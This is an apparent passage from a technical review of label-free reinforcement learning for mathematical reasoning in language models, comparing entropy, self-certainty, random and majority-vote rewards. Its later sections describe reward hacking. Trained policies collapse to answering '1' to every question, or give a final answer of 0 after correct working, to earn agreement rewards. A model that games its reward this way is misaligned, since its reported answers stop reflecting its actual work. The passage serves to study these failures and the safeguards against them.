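$$r_{\text{token}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t),\qquad r_{\text{sequence}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t)$$

Neither reward is divided by the length of the response, so both penalise length as well as uncertainty. Suppose one response has 1,000 tokens with an average entropy of 0.3 nats and another has 500 tokens averaging 0.5. Their token-entropy rewards are −300 and −250, so the second response gets the higher reward even though the model was less certain per token on average.

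Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, on 35,000 mathematics questions, and a different 7B model on 25,000 programming questions. They sampled four rollouts per question and used a validation set to decide when to stop training. For comparison, they also trained on the same questions with gold rewards, using GRPO and the similar RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others.

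| Training | MATH500 (%) | Average of five mathematics tests (%) | Average of two coding tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| Gold reward, GRPO | 71.8 | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| Gold reward, RLOO | 73.0 | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| Summed token entropy | 70.8 | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| Whole-sequence log-probability | 67.2 | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| Entropy as a direct loss | 67.2 | 40.2 | 22.8 |

The direct loss, which doesn't compare rollouts, needed one sample per question and about a thirteenth of the computation, but it barely helped with code.

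Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used the average token entropy instead and called their method RENT. A policy can lower this average by repeating itself. They trained six instruction-tuned models. Except on GSM8K, they mostly trained on the test questions, without the answers, so the gains may not carry over to new questions. Certainty about the tokens of the final answer correlated with accuracy better than certainty elsewhere in the response.

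In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten steps on a single question, using average token entropy directly as the loss. The question asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Its reference answer is 12.8 and should be 12.7, but the error has no effect because the loss doesn't depend on it. The model's accuracy rose from 53.0 to 78.8 per cent on MATH500, and from 29.2 to 51.1 per cent on average over six tests. When training continued past step 10, the loss kept falling, but accuracy fell too.

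The 78.8 per cent is probably closer to a best case than a typical result. Runs with identical settings but different random seeds gave average scores that differed by as much as a factor of two. Gao, Chen and colleagues trained 13,440 models and chose a sampling temperature of 0.5 for their reported results because scores varied more at that temperature, which allowed higher peak scores.

Agarwal and colleagues set two conditions for success: certainty must correlate with correctness on the task, and the model must already be capable of the task. They tested the first on predicting an individual's values from that person's earlier statements, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.9 per cent before training and at most 66.3 after. They tested the second on MATH500, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 40.6 per cent to 41.0 with rewards based on token entropy, compared with 52.0 with gold rewards.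 Gao, Chen and colleagues likewise found that Llama-3.1-8B gained about a point on average and lost six on MATH500. A Qwen model already trained on gold rewards fell from 49.3 to 44.5 per cent on average.

These methods also depended on labels more than their descriptions suggest. Choosing when to stop training requires a validation set with known answers. Gao, Chen and colleagues picked their one question because the model sometimes got it right and sometimes wrong, which they could only learn by checking its answers against the correct one.

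### More finished answers, but not more right ones

*No Free Lunch* followed training for longer. Zhang and colleagues compared self-certainty, average token entropy and length-normalised log-probability as rewards on the MATH training problems, with eight rollouts per problem and a KL penalty of 0.005. The table gives MATH500 accuracy in per cent for two of the rewards.

| Model | Reward | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
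|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Token entropy | 52.4 | 54.0 | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Self-certainty | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Token entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-certainty | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Token entropy | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
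| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Token entropy | 53.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 | 70.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Self-certainty | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Token entropy | 63.6 | 61.9 | 52.4 | collapsed | collapsed |

Log-probability collapsed on Qwen2.5-3B before step 20. On the two Qwen3 models it ended between the other rewards.

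Zhang and colleagues summarise the pattern as a gain within about 20 steps, then a decline that eventually goes below the starting point. This matches the self-certainty results on the general-purpose models, but not those on Qwen2.5-Math, which they say kept improving because of its strong prior knowledge of the subject, or the token-entropy results on the Qwen3 models, which were still 11 to 20 points ahead at step 80.

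But the same Qwen3-4B runs had very different results on the 2025 AIME. With token entropy, accuracy rose from 50.0 to 61.5 per cent at step 20, then fell to 30.8 at step 80. Zhang and colleagues allowed 3,072 tokens per response on MATH500 and 20,480 on the AIME. A policy that learns to write less will score better where the cap used to cut off its responses, but may score worse where it had room for longer reasoning. The AIME problems are also harder, so the cap may not account for the whole difference.

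For Qwen2.5-3B, Zhang and colleagues counted right answers separately from correctly formatted ones. Before training, 291 of 496 responses contained the right answer, but 31 of these lacked the required box around it and earned nothing. At step 20, 289 responses were right and only one of them had no box. The score had risen by almost six points while the number of right answers had fallen by two. By step 40, 261 were right. (The paper prints 235, but its own breakdown shows that the totals for right and wrong answers are swapped in that row.)

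This count covers only one model, and that model's gain was modest. The paper's examples suggest something similar happened on Qwen3-1.7B. On one problem, the untrained model reached the right answer after about 2,800 tokens, then compared two ways of writing it, −13x + 3 and 3 − 13x, and hit the token cap before boxing either.

Why did the instruction-tuned model not improve? Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that its entropy was already low. To test this they blended the parameters of the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model:

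$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=r\,\theta_{\text{instruct}}+(1-r)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

They then trained each blend on self-certainty. The blends with r of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 started with entropies of 0.812, 0.828, 0.709 and 0.489, and all improved. Those with r of 0.2 and 1 started at 0.436 and 0.377 and improved little or not at all. This fits the explanation, but blends with a larger share of the instruction-tuned model presumably also format their answers better. If the gain comes from learning to box answers, a model that already boxes them has little to gain, whatever its entropy. Measuring each blend's format errors would help separate the effect of entropy from that of formatting.

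### Why "but" and "wait" become rarer

Zhang and colleagues listed 14 transition words, including "but", "wait", "suppose", "maybe" and "check". With self-certainty as the reward, these words fell from 5.4 to 3.4 per cent of Qwen3-1.7B's output over 80 steps, and from 0.7 to 0.3 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's.

Entropy is high wherever the text could reasonably continue in several ways. After "2 + 3 =", a model might put 0.99 of its probability on "5" and the rest on one other token, which gives an entropy of 0.06 nats. After a completed step, the model might conclude, carry on or go back. If it gives "Therefore" a probability of 0.4, and "Let", "But" and "Wait" 0.2 each, the entropy is 1.33 nats.

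*When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026) found the same division after grouping tokens by how their entropy changed during training. Digits and operators fell into a low-entropy group, words such as "so" and "therefore" into a middle one, and "perhaps", "maybe" and "suppose" into a high one. Capitalized "Wait" was in the middle group and lowercase "wait" in the high group, perhaps because the first is a stock sentence opening and the second an interruption.

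The entropy at a position depends on the whole distribution, so it is the same whether the model samples "Wait" or "Therefore". The rewards differ because of what follows. The model usually goes on to the answer after "Therefore", but "Wait" leads it to re-examine the problem and make more uncertain choices, which lowers the reward. GRPO compares the two rollouts and reinforces the one that went directly to the answer. A log-probability reward also penalizes the word "Wait" itself if it has probability 0.2 and "Therefore" has 0.4, since log 0.2 is lower than log 0.4.

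Some of this checking was useless, like the hesitation over −13x + 3, but some of it catches errors. That problem asks for the remainder when a polynomial of degree ten is divided by x² − 1. After 40 steps of token-entropy training, Qwen3-1.7B solved it briefly and correctly. After 80 steps, it set up the solution correctly but added 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x to get −5x instead of −13x, and gave −5x + 3 as its answer. Substituting x = 1 would have exposed the error, because the polynomial equals −10 there and −5x + 3 equals −2.

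The loss of transition words doesn't explain the whole decline in accuracy. In Qwen3-4B these words levelled off at about 4.4 per cent from step 20, while accuracy with the self-certainty reward kept falling, from 57.1 to 52.2 per cent. Qwen2.5-3B used few such words to begin with. Their disappearance is better read as a symptom of a policy that no longer explores alternatives.

### Random rewards as a control

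If entropy rewards work because certain answers tend to be right, they should do much better than rewards that carry no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model in two of the three original reports, on a series of increasingly useless rewards. It started at 49.4 per cent on MATH500. After 300 steps it had gained:

| Reward of 1 for | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
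|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

Coin-flip rewards bring the model to 70.8 per cent, the same score Agarwal and colleagues reported for token entropy on the same model. The training data and test settings differed, so the exact match is a coincidence. Still, a score of about 70 by this model on this test is no evidence that entropy identifies correct answers.

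The gains depended on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved reliably with every reward except the random one. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, started at 9.0 per cent and improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with the useless rewards.

Shao and colleagues link the difference to a behaviour Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned in pretraining. In 65 per cent of its responses, it wrote Python code and made up the output, since nothing ran the code. Its accuracy was 60.9 per cent on those responses and 28.0 per cent on the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6 per cent. Forcing responses to begin "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15.0 points without training. The same opening lowered accuracy by 19.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B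 and 21.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

A coin-flip reward can push a policy in a consistent direction because GRPO's clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently, even though the advantages average out to zero. Once a token's probability has moved too far from its old value, typically by more than 20 per cent, clipping blocks updates that would move it further and allows those that bring it back. A token that started at 0.5 is therefore held between 0.4 and 0.6. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token that started at 0.85, whose lower limit is 0.68 and whose upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping brings this token back up when it falls too far but never brings it back down, so tokens that were already likely tend to become more likely.

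When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping in three ways, none of the runs reproduced the steady improvement within 650 steps, and individual runs drifted up or down by chance. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* makes clipping its main explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation*, a 2025 study of clipping and random rewards, similarly finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, and warns that low entropy can't replace an informative reward.

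So a random reward is a weak form of sharpening, and a certainty reward that only matches it may be improving the model by sharpening alone. A certainty reward has to beat a random one to show that certainty helps pick out correct rollouts. Zhao and colleagues' self-certainty reward did this on Qwen2.5-3B, which random rewards badly damaged.

On Qwen2.5-Math, it may not even matter much whether training raises or lowers entropy. Wang, in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, examines an earlier finding that a term raising entropy, with no reward for answers, improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 27.4 points on MATH500. Such training also collapses eventually, but an early gain of that size makes it hard to attribute similar gains in this model family to low entropy.

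### Memorised questions and low starting scores

Wu and colleagues suspected that the Qwen models' training data included the test questions. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each question and checked whether the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
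| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the truncated MATH500 questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for Llama. It scored 2.0 per cent on the newer LiveMathBench. This is strong evidence that the model had memorised much of MATH500.

To test the effect of rewards without memorised answers, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those with five and ten steps. Because the answers have many decimal places, they gave partial credit for near misses. Correct rewards steadily improved the model until it outperformed the best of 16 samples from the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable and at best marginal gains, which faded as the expressions grew longer. Rewarding wrong answers ruined the model's performance. They conclude that random rewards help on MATH500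 by bringing out answers the model has memorised, not by encouraging it to write code.

Long arithmetic leaves little room for choosing a method, so even a model with a useful but neglected way of reasoning might gain nothing there. Wu and colleagues also didn't test any certainty reward on it.

Later papers have argued both sides. *Exploration vs Exploitation* points out that its training questions don't appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This addresses concerns about the training data, but Wu and colleagues' main evidence concerns the test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation explanation by tracing memorisation to particular layers of the network. However, it counts questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what is in dispute. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models'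 training data ended, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for rewarding correct answers, while the other rewards produced changes ranging from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5.

Memorisation can't explain every gain from rewarding low entropy. On Minerva Math, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost no questions, Agarwal and colleagues reported a rise from 14.7 to 30.9 per cent, and Gao, Chen and colleagues reported a rise from 11.0 to 35.3 per cent. Those gains are open to a different objection, that the starting scores were too low.

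Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the results of seven popular papers, including three on confidence rewards, with the official Qwen results and other standardised evaluations. Most of the papers understated the starting model's score, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the correctly evaluated untrained one. Better prompts, answer extraction, sampling temperatures and length limits could have produced the same gains without training. One cause of the low starting scores, identified by Wu and colleagues, is that the official chat template sharply lowers the scores of the Qwen base models. Much of the apparent gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B only restores the score it gets without the template.

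The starting scores above show how much the baseline varies between research groups. Agarwal, Shao, Gao and their colleagues scored essentially the same untrained model at 43.8, 49.4 and 53.0 per cent respectively on MATH500. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's group, an irrelevant prompt raised the model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. That is nearly as large as the gain from 300 steps of training with random rewards, and it supports the critics regardless of how the prompt affects the model.

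Agarwal and colleagues also tested lower entropy on models that already format their answers properly. They adjusted the token scores during generation without changing the parameters. Average mathematics scores rose by 1.5 to 2.2 points on three instruction-tuned models. Lowering the sampling temperature to reach a target entropy instead did better on two of the three.

### Certainty or brevity?

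The 2026 study by Zhang, Cheng and Chu avoids the problem of memorised questions by including the 2026 AIME, which appeared after all of its models. It also separates certainty from length. Alongside summed and average token entropy, it tests a reward of −T/T_max, the length of the response as a fraction of the maximum, which contains no information about certainty at all. There was no KL penalty. Every run on these rewards eventually collapsed, so the scores come from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. The columns marked "all" cover every problem in six tests, in per cent:

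| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B, all | Qwen3-8B, all | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, all | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 41.0 | 43.9 | 9.2 |
| Gold | 51.0 | 62.6 | 47.4 | 36.2 |
| Summed token entropy | 52.2 | 60.7 | 44.4 | 34.2 |
| Average token entropy | 51.2 | 55.7 | 44.0 | 19.2 |
| Brevity alone | 52.7 | 63.1 | 44.7 | 36.7 |

On both Qwen3 models, rewarding brevity alone did slightly better than rewarding correct answers, and it also beat both entropy rewards. On the larger model, the entropy reward that penalises length did better than the one that doesn't. A fifth reward, which favoured certainty but gave longer responses higher scores, made every model collapse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct collapsed immediately under all five rewards.

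The probable reason is the 4,096-token limit. Before training, Qwen3-8B did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which makes sense if its long traces were being cut off. Doubling the limit raised its score on the 2026 AIME from 9.2 to 28.1 per cent without any training. Truncation would also explain why pass@10 rose from 58.3 to 71.9 per cent with summed entropy, alongside the rise in pass@1. Sharpening alone shouldn't raise pass@10, but a model whose ten attempts all run out of tokens can improve on both measures by learning to finish within the limit.

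Training still helped with the larger limit of 8,192 tokens. On the 2026 AIME, Qwen3-8B reached 44.4 per cent with average entropy, 43.8 with gold rewards and 50.0 with brevity alone, but the test has only 30 problems, so these differences are too small to rank the three rewards. Over all six tests, the best reward was a variant of summed entropy that depends mostly on the most likely token. It reached 68.9 per cent, compared with 67.8 for brevity and 64.8 for average entropy. Rewarding certainty may therefore add to the gains from brevity when the token limit is looser, though even this limit is tight for a model of this kind.

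Zhang, Cheng and Chu also picture success and failure with what they call *manifold envelopment*. They plot a policy's average entropy on the low, middle and high groups of tokens as a point in three dimensions, then measure the volume the points cover during training. Successful runs stayed within a compact region. The volume shrank to 0.006 for Qwen3-8B with the reward for longer responses and reached 8.125 for Llama with summed entropy. These volumes describe runs whose outcome is already known, and the successful runs end at their peak while the failed ones end at zero accuracy. It is untested whether an early volume could warn of collapse.

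The gain best supported after all these controls is that a capable model learns to finish its answer within the limit and put it where the checker can read it. This helps anyone who has to run the model under such a limit, and on the Qwen3 models it extends to problems they cannot have memorised. But a length penalty produces most of this gain, and a better prompt or a higher limit can produce much of it without training. The large MATH500 gains on Qwen2.5-Math are weak evidence for anything more, since random rewards produce gains nearly as large. The remaining evidence that rewarding certainty itself helps is the advantage over random rewards that Zhao and colleagues found on Qwen2.5-3B, and perhaps the lead of about one point that one entropy reward had over rewarding brevity on Qwen3-8B.

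## Rewarding agreement among a model's own answers

A policy can raise a certainty reward by adding predictable text to a response or cutting uncertain text. These changes don't affect a majority-vote reward, which depends only on final answers. But rollouts that agree on a wrong answer receive just as high a reward, and with enough training, policies learn to produce them.

### Voting on the test questions

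Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, trained models on test questions without giving them the answers. For each question, an update has five steps:

1. The current policy writes 64 rollouts.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each one.
3. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
4. The program keeps 32 of the rollouts, to save computation, and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if not.
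5. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages and updates the policy.

The next vote on the same question uses the updated policy, so the label can change during training.

Zuo and colleagues trained separately on each test. Some of their results, in per cent before and after training, were:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
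| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

AMC is a school competition easier than the AIME, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as fast as when trained on the same questions with the correct answers. On AMC, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority vote. Fine-tuning once on a fixed set of majority answers would probably not exceed that initial accuracy, but during this training the votes improved along with the policy.

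The objections to entropy rewards also apply to the gains on Qwen2.5-Math, since that model had memorised much of MATH500 and improved by 21 points there with coin-flip rewards. Zuo and colleagues' breakdown by difficulty also suggests that unfinished answers lowered the scores before training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B initially solved 25.9 per cent of the easiest MATH500 problems but 36.3 per cent of the medium-difficulty ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a cap of 3,072. Since it did worse on easier problems, it was probably continuing past the answer rather than failing at the mathematics. After training on the easiest problems, it wrote 624 tokens on average and solved 71.2 per cent of them, a gain of 45 points, compared with 17 points on the hardest problems.

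Llama's 15-point gain on MATH500 is harder to dismiss, because there is little sign that Llama had memorised the test. Training on token entropy had improved the same model by less than half a point, though that result came from different questions.

### Correct rewards from wrong labels

At the start of training on the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote was right on only 37 per cent of the questions. Yet 92 per cent of the rewards matched rewards based on the correct answers, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit".

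Suppose eight rollouts are all wrong and end in 3, 3, 5, 7, 8, 11, 12 and 20. The pseudo-label is the most common answer, 3, so the first two rollouts wrongly earn 1 and the other six correctly earn 0. Six of the eight rewards are correct despite the wrong label because the wrong answers are scattered. On the AIME, the untrained model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6 per cent of its responses. A correct label makes every reward correct, so all the errors came from the 63 per cent of questions with wrong labels, where about one reward in eight was wrong.

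The share of correct rewards overstates the quality of the signal. In the example, a gold reward would give every rollout 0 and leave the policy unchanged, whereas the vote gives the two rollouts ending in 3 an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Fewer rewards are also correct by luck if training makes wrong answers agree. If six of the eight rollouts ended in 3, only two rewards would be correct. In Zuo and colleagues' run, reward accuracy stayed above 75 per cent.

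Sampling more rollouts does not solve the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong vote. The sample may be unrepresentative, or the policy may really favour a wrong answer. For questions with two possible answers, they prove that the chance of an unrepresentative vote is at most

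$$\exp\!\left(-2m\left(\rho-\tfrac12\right)^2\right)$$

where m is the number of votes and ρ is the policy's chance of being right on one attempt. If ρ is 0.6, a vote of 15 is right 79 per cent of the time and a vote of 65 about 95 per cent. If ρ is 0.4, the same votes are right 21 and 5 per cent of the time. More votes make the outcome more predictable, including when it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues show that a policy's own answers generally aren't enough to tell which case applies. Their training method makes more cautious updates when the vote is close, and it matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. It doesn't protect against a wrong answer that wins by a wide margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training can then reward the popular wrong answer, so that its share of the vote grows from round to round.

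### Longer training on more questions

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that a majority-voting reward could fail completely. Zuo and colleagues, who wrote that majority voting mitigates reward hacking, had used the same reward on much smaller test sets, such as the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME.

Shafayat and colleagues call their method Self-Rewarded Training. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated 32 rollouts for each of 16 questions. All 32 were used for training, but only those with a readable answer were counted in the vote. The updates used RLOO and a KL penalty of 0.001. They trained on three sets of problems and tested each policy on AMC and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, averaging over 32 attempts per question.

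Rewarding agreement with the vote worked about as well as gold rewards on 12,000 MATH problems and on 919 AIME problems from before 2024. The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems, mostly from competitions, and is harder than MATH. On DAPO, test accuracy at first rose as fast as with gold rewards, but it peaked at about 400–600 steps and then collapsed, while the gold-reward run kept improving. The peak was about 75 per cent of the gold-reward run's final accuracy.

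A full pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so the peak came roughly halfway through the first pass, and repeated questions can't explain the decline. The good result on AIME problems is also weak evidence about longer training, because ten passes through 919 problems take only about 570 steps. The policy also collapsed on MATH when training continued beyond two passes. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base collapsed on DAPO but not on MATH, and had mixed results on the AIME problems.

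The collapse on DAPO was abrupt. The majority-vote reward jumped, the policy's divergence from the starting model rose sharply and test accuracy fell at about the same time. After 1,200 steps, the policy was answering every question with a few incoherent tokens and a boxed 1. When asked how many perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 (the correct answer is 8), it wrote "espionage", a dash and the boxed 1. When asked for 2³ − 1³ + 4³ − 3³ + … + 18³ − 17³ (the correct answer is 3159), it wrote "drained", the boxed 1 and some fragments of code.

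Here the text became nearly random while the answer became fixed, whereas certainty rewards push a policy towards predictable text. The vote counts only final answers, so it does not reward the policy for keeping the preceding text coherent. A trainer who watched only for falling token entropy would miss this kind of collapse.

### Why one constant answer maximises the reward

Let p(a | x) be the probability that the policy's response to question x ends in answer a. In a large group, the share of rollouts that match the majority is close to the probability of the most likely answer. The average reward over all questions is therefore approximately

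$$J=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a p(a\mid x)\right]$$

This formula does not include the correct answer. If a policy gives one answer 60 per cent of the time on every question, J is 0.6, whether or not that answer is right. If it answers "1" to every question, J reaches its maximum of 1. A policy that solves every problem also reaches the maximum, but giving the same answer every time is easier to learn.

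Once every rollout agrees, all the advantages are zero, so the vote provides no signal that could undo the habit. The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the starting model, but only weakly. With a coefficient of 0.001, the divergence over a whole response would have to reach 400 nats to cancel a rise in reward from 0.6 to 1.

Hard questions probably make the habit of guessing 1 easier to acquire. When the answers are scattered, a few guesses of 1 can win the vote, so the same guess can earn the reward on many questions even though their correct answers differ. Shafayat and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by training on the easiest third of DAPO, selected either by the untrained model's accuracy or by the size of its majority, which needs no answer key. Neither selection led to collapse in three passes, which took about as many steps as one pass through the full set. The reward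 also quickly reached about 0.9, which left little room for more agreement to raise it.

Another remedy was to collect the votes once, from the untrained model, and keep those labels throughout. Training was then stable and about as effective as with updated votes. This seems to conflict with the Intuitor experiment, in which a frozen scorer made hacking easier. But a frozen self-certainty score can be raised by adding familiar text to any response, whereas a frozen label is tied to one question. A policy that always answers 1 then earns a reward only on questions whose label happens to be 1. The labels may still be wrong, but the policy can't change them. (With a small labelled validation set, a trainer can also simply stop at the peak.)

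When Shafayat and colleagues trained a policy on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, it settled on one answer to nearly every question, but the answers differed between questions and accuracy stayed high. Their explanation is that, with so few questions, the policy reaches agreement on each one before it finds a shortcut that works for all of them, and the learning signal then disappears. This would also explain why Zuo and colleagues saw no collapse to a constant answer. However, Shafayat and colleagues found that training improved the majority vote only modestly, so much of the benefit on small test sets may come from making single answers as good as the initial majority vote.

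### Correct working with a wrong final answer

A policy can learn to give the same answer to every question without losing its ability to reason. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote. Accuracy rose, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, the policy correctly worked out that preparing a sucrose solution of a given concentration with 100 grams of water takes 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the correct formula, τ₀/k, and again answered 0. Both rollouts earned the full reward because the rest of the group had also answered 0.

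Judged only by the accuracy of its final answers, this policy would look unable to solve either problem. Checking that the text is coherent would also miss the hack, but comparing the working with the final answer would reveal it. The contrast with the "espionage" response may be due to how far each run had gone or to a difference between the models.

Rahman and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles to find out when weak supervision works. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved without collapsing when the reward came from majority votes. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried.

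Wrong labels alone do not explain these failures. In a separate experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer and kept the labels fixed. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent of the labels wrong. Llama models, and Qwen models on the graph puzzles, got worse once 50 per cent were wrong. Since Qwen models could improve despite so many fixed errors but mostly failed when the labels came from votes, the greater danger seems to be labels that change with the policy. Shafayat and colleagues' results with frozen labels also suggest this.

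The models that learned best from weak supervision were those whose training reward rose slowly. Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight mathematics problems with correct answers and measured when the reward first reached 99 per cent of its maximum. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps, by which point its MATH500 accuracy had risen 29.7 points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps and had gained 10.8 points. They conclude that Llama was memorising answers. Formatting may account for part of the difference in gains, because the Llama model had already been instruction-tuned and the Qwen model had not.

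One possible explanation is *faithfulness*, meaning whether a reasoning trace supports the final answer, as judged by OpenAI's o3 model. In mathematics, Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, but its correct answers more often came with reasoning that did not justify them. In science, nearly all the models' correct answers were faithful, so faithfulness alone did not distinguish the models. The variety of approaches among faithful responses identified the best learner in all three subjects, but only a handful of models were compared.

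Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions, and then trained it on majority votes. The majority-vote training improved accuracy substantially only after fine-tuning on the full traces. The gains were largest when the model had first been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on traces made the reasoning more faithful, but it also taught the model other things, such as writing at length, so the experiment does not show that faithfulness caused the gains. The fine-tuning also makes majority voting less appealing as a way to avoid labels, since Rahman and colleagues kept only traces whose final answers were correct.

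### Rewarding the size of each group of answers

A majority vote treats a close runner-up the same as a rare answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises it for discarding this difference in frequency, particularly because the correct answer is not always the most common one.

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents EMPO, a method developed at about the same time as TTRL. EMPO clusters a model's rollouts for a question by meaning, then rewards each rollout with the fraction of all the rollouts that fall in its cluster. For mathematics, it uses text-matching rules to identify equivalent answers. For free-form answers, a small language model can judge whether two responses imply each other, so the method also works on questions without a single numerical answer.

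Suppose eight rollouts form clusters of four, three and one:

| Cluster size | Majority-vote reward | Advantage | EMPO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.5 | +0.77 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.375 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.125 | −2.32 |

EMPO suppresses the cluster of three much less than a majority vote does, but it suppresses the single response more than twice as strongly. It therefore helps most when the correct answer is already common among the model's responses.

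In the published version, EMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on several mathematics tests from 33.7 to 51.6 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro from 32.1 to 50.1 per cent. The second gain is smaller when measured against another of Zhang, Wu and colleagues' baselines, in which the 7B model scored 46.8 per cent without EMPO training when given five worked examples in the prompt. The 3B model gained much more over this baseline, scoring 44.7 per cent after EMPO and 35.3 per cent with the examples alone.

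Zhang, Wu and colleagues recognised that a policy could exploit the reward by becoming confident in a common wrong answer. Their safeguard uses *semantic entropy*, which measures how spread out the group is over its clusters:

$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,\qquad \delta_{\text{low}}<H<\delta_{\text{high}}$$

Here p_j is the share of rollouts in cluster j. EMPO trains only on questions whose H lies between the two thresholds. The upper threshold removes questions with widely scattered answers, where a few matching guesses could earn the highest reward. The lower threshold removes questions on which the policy already nearly agrees, which limits how far training can push it towards unanimity.

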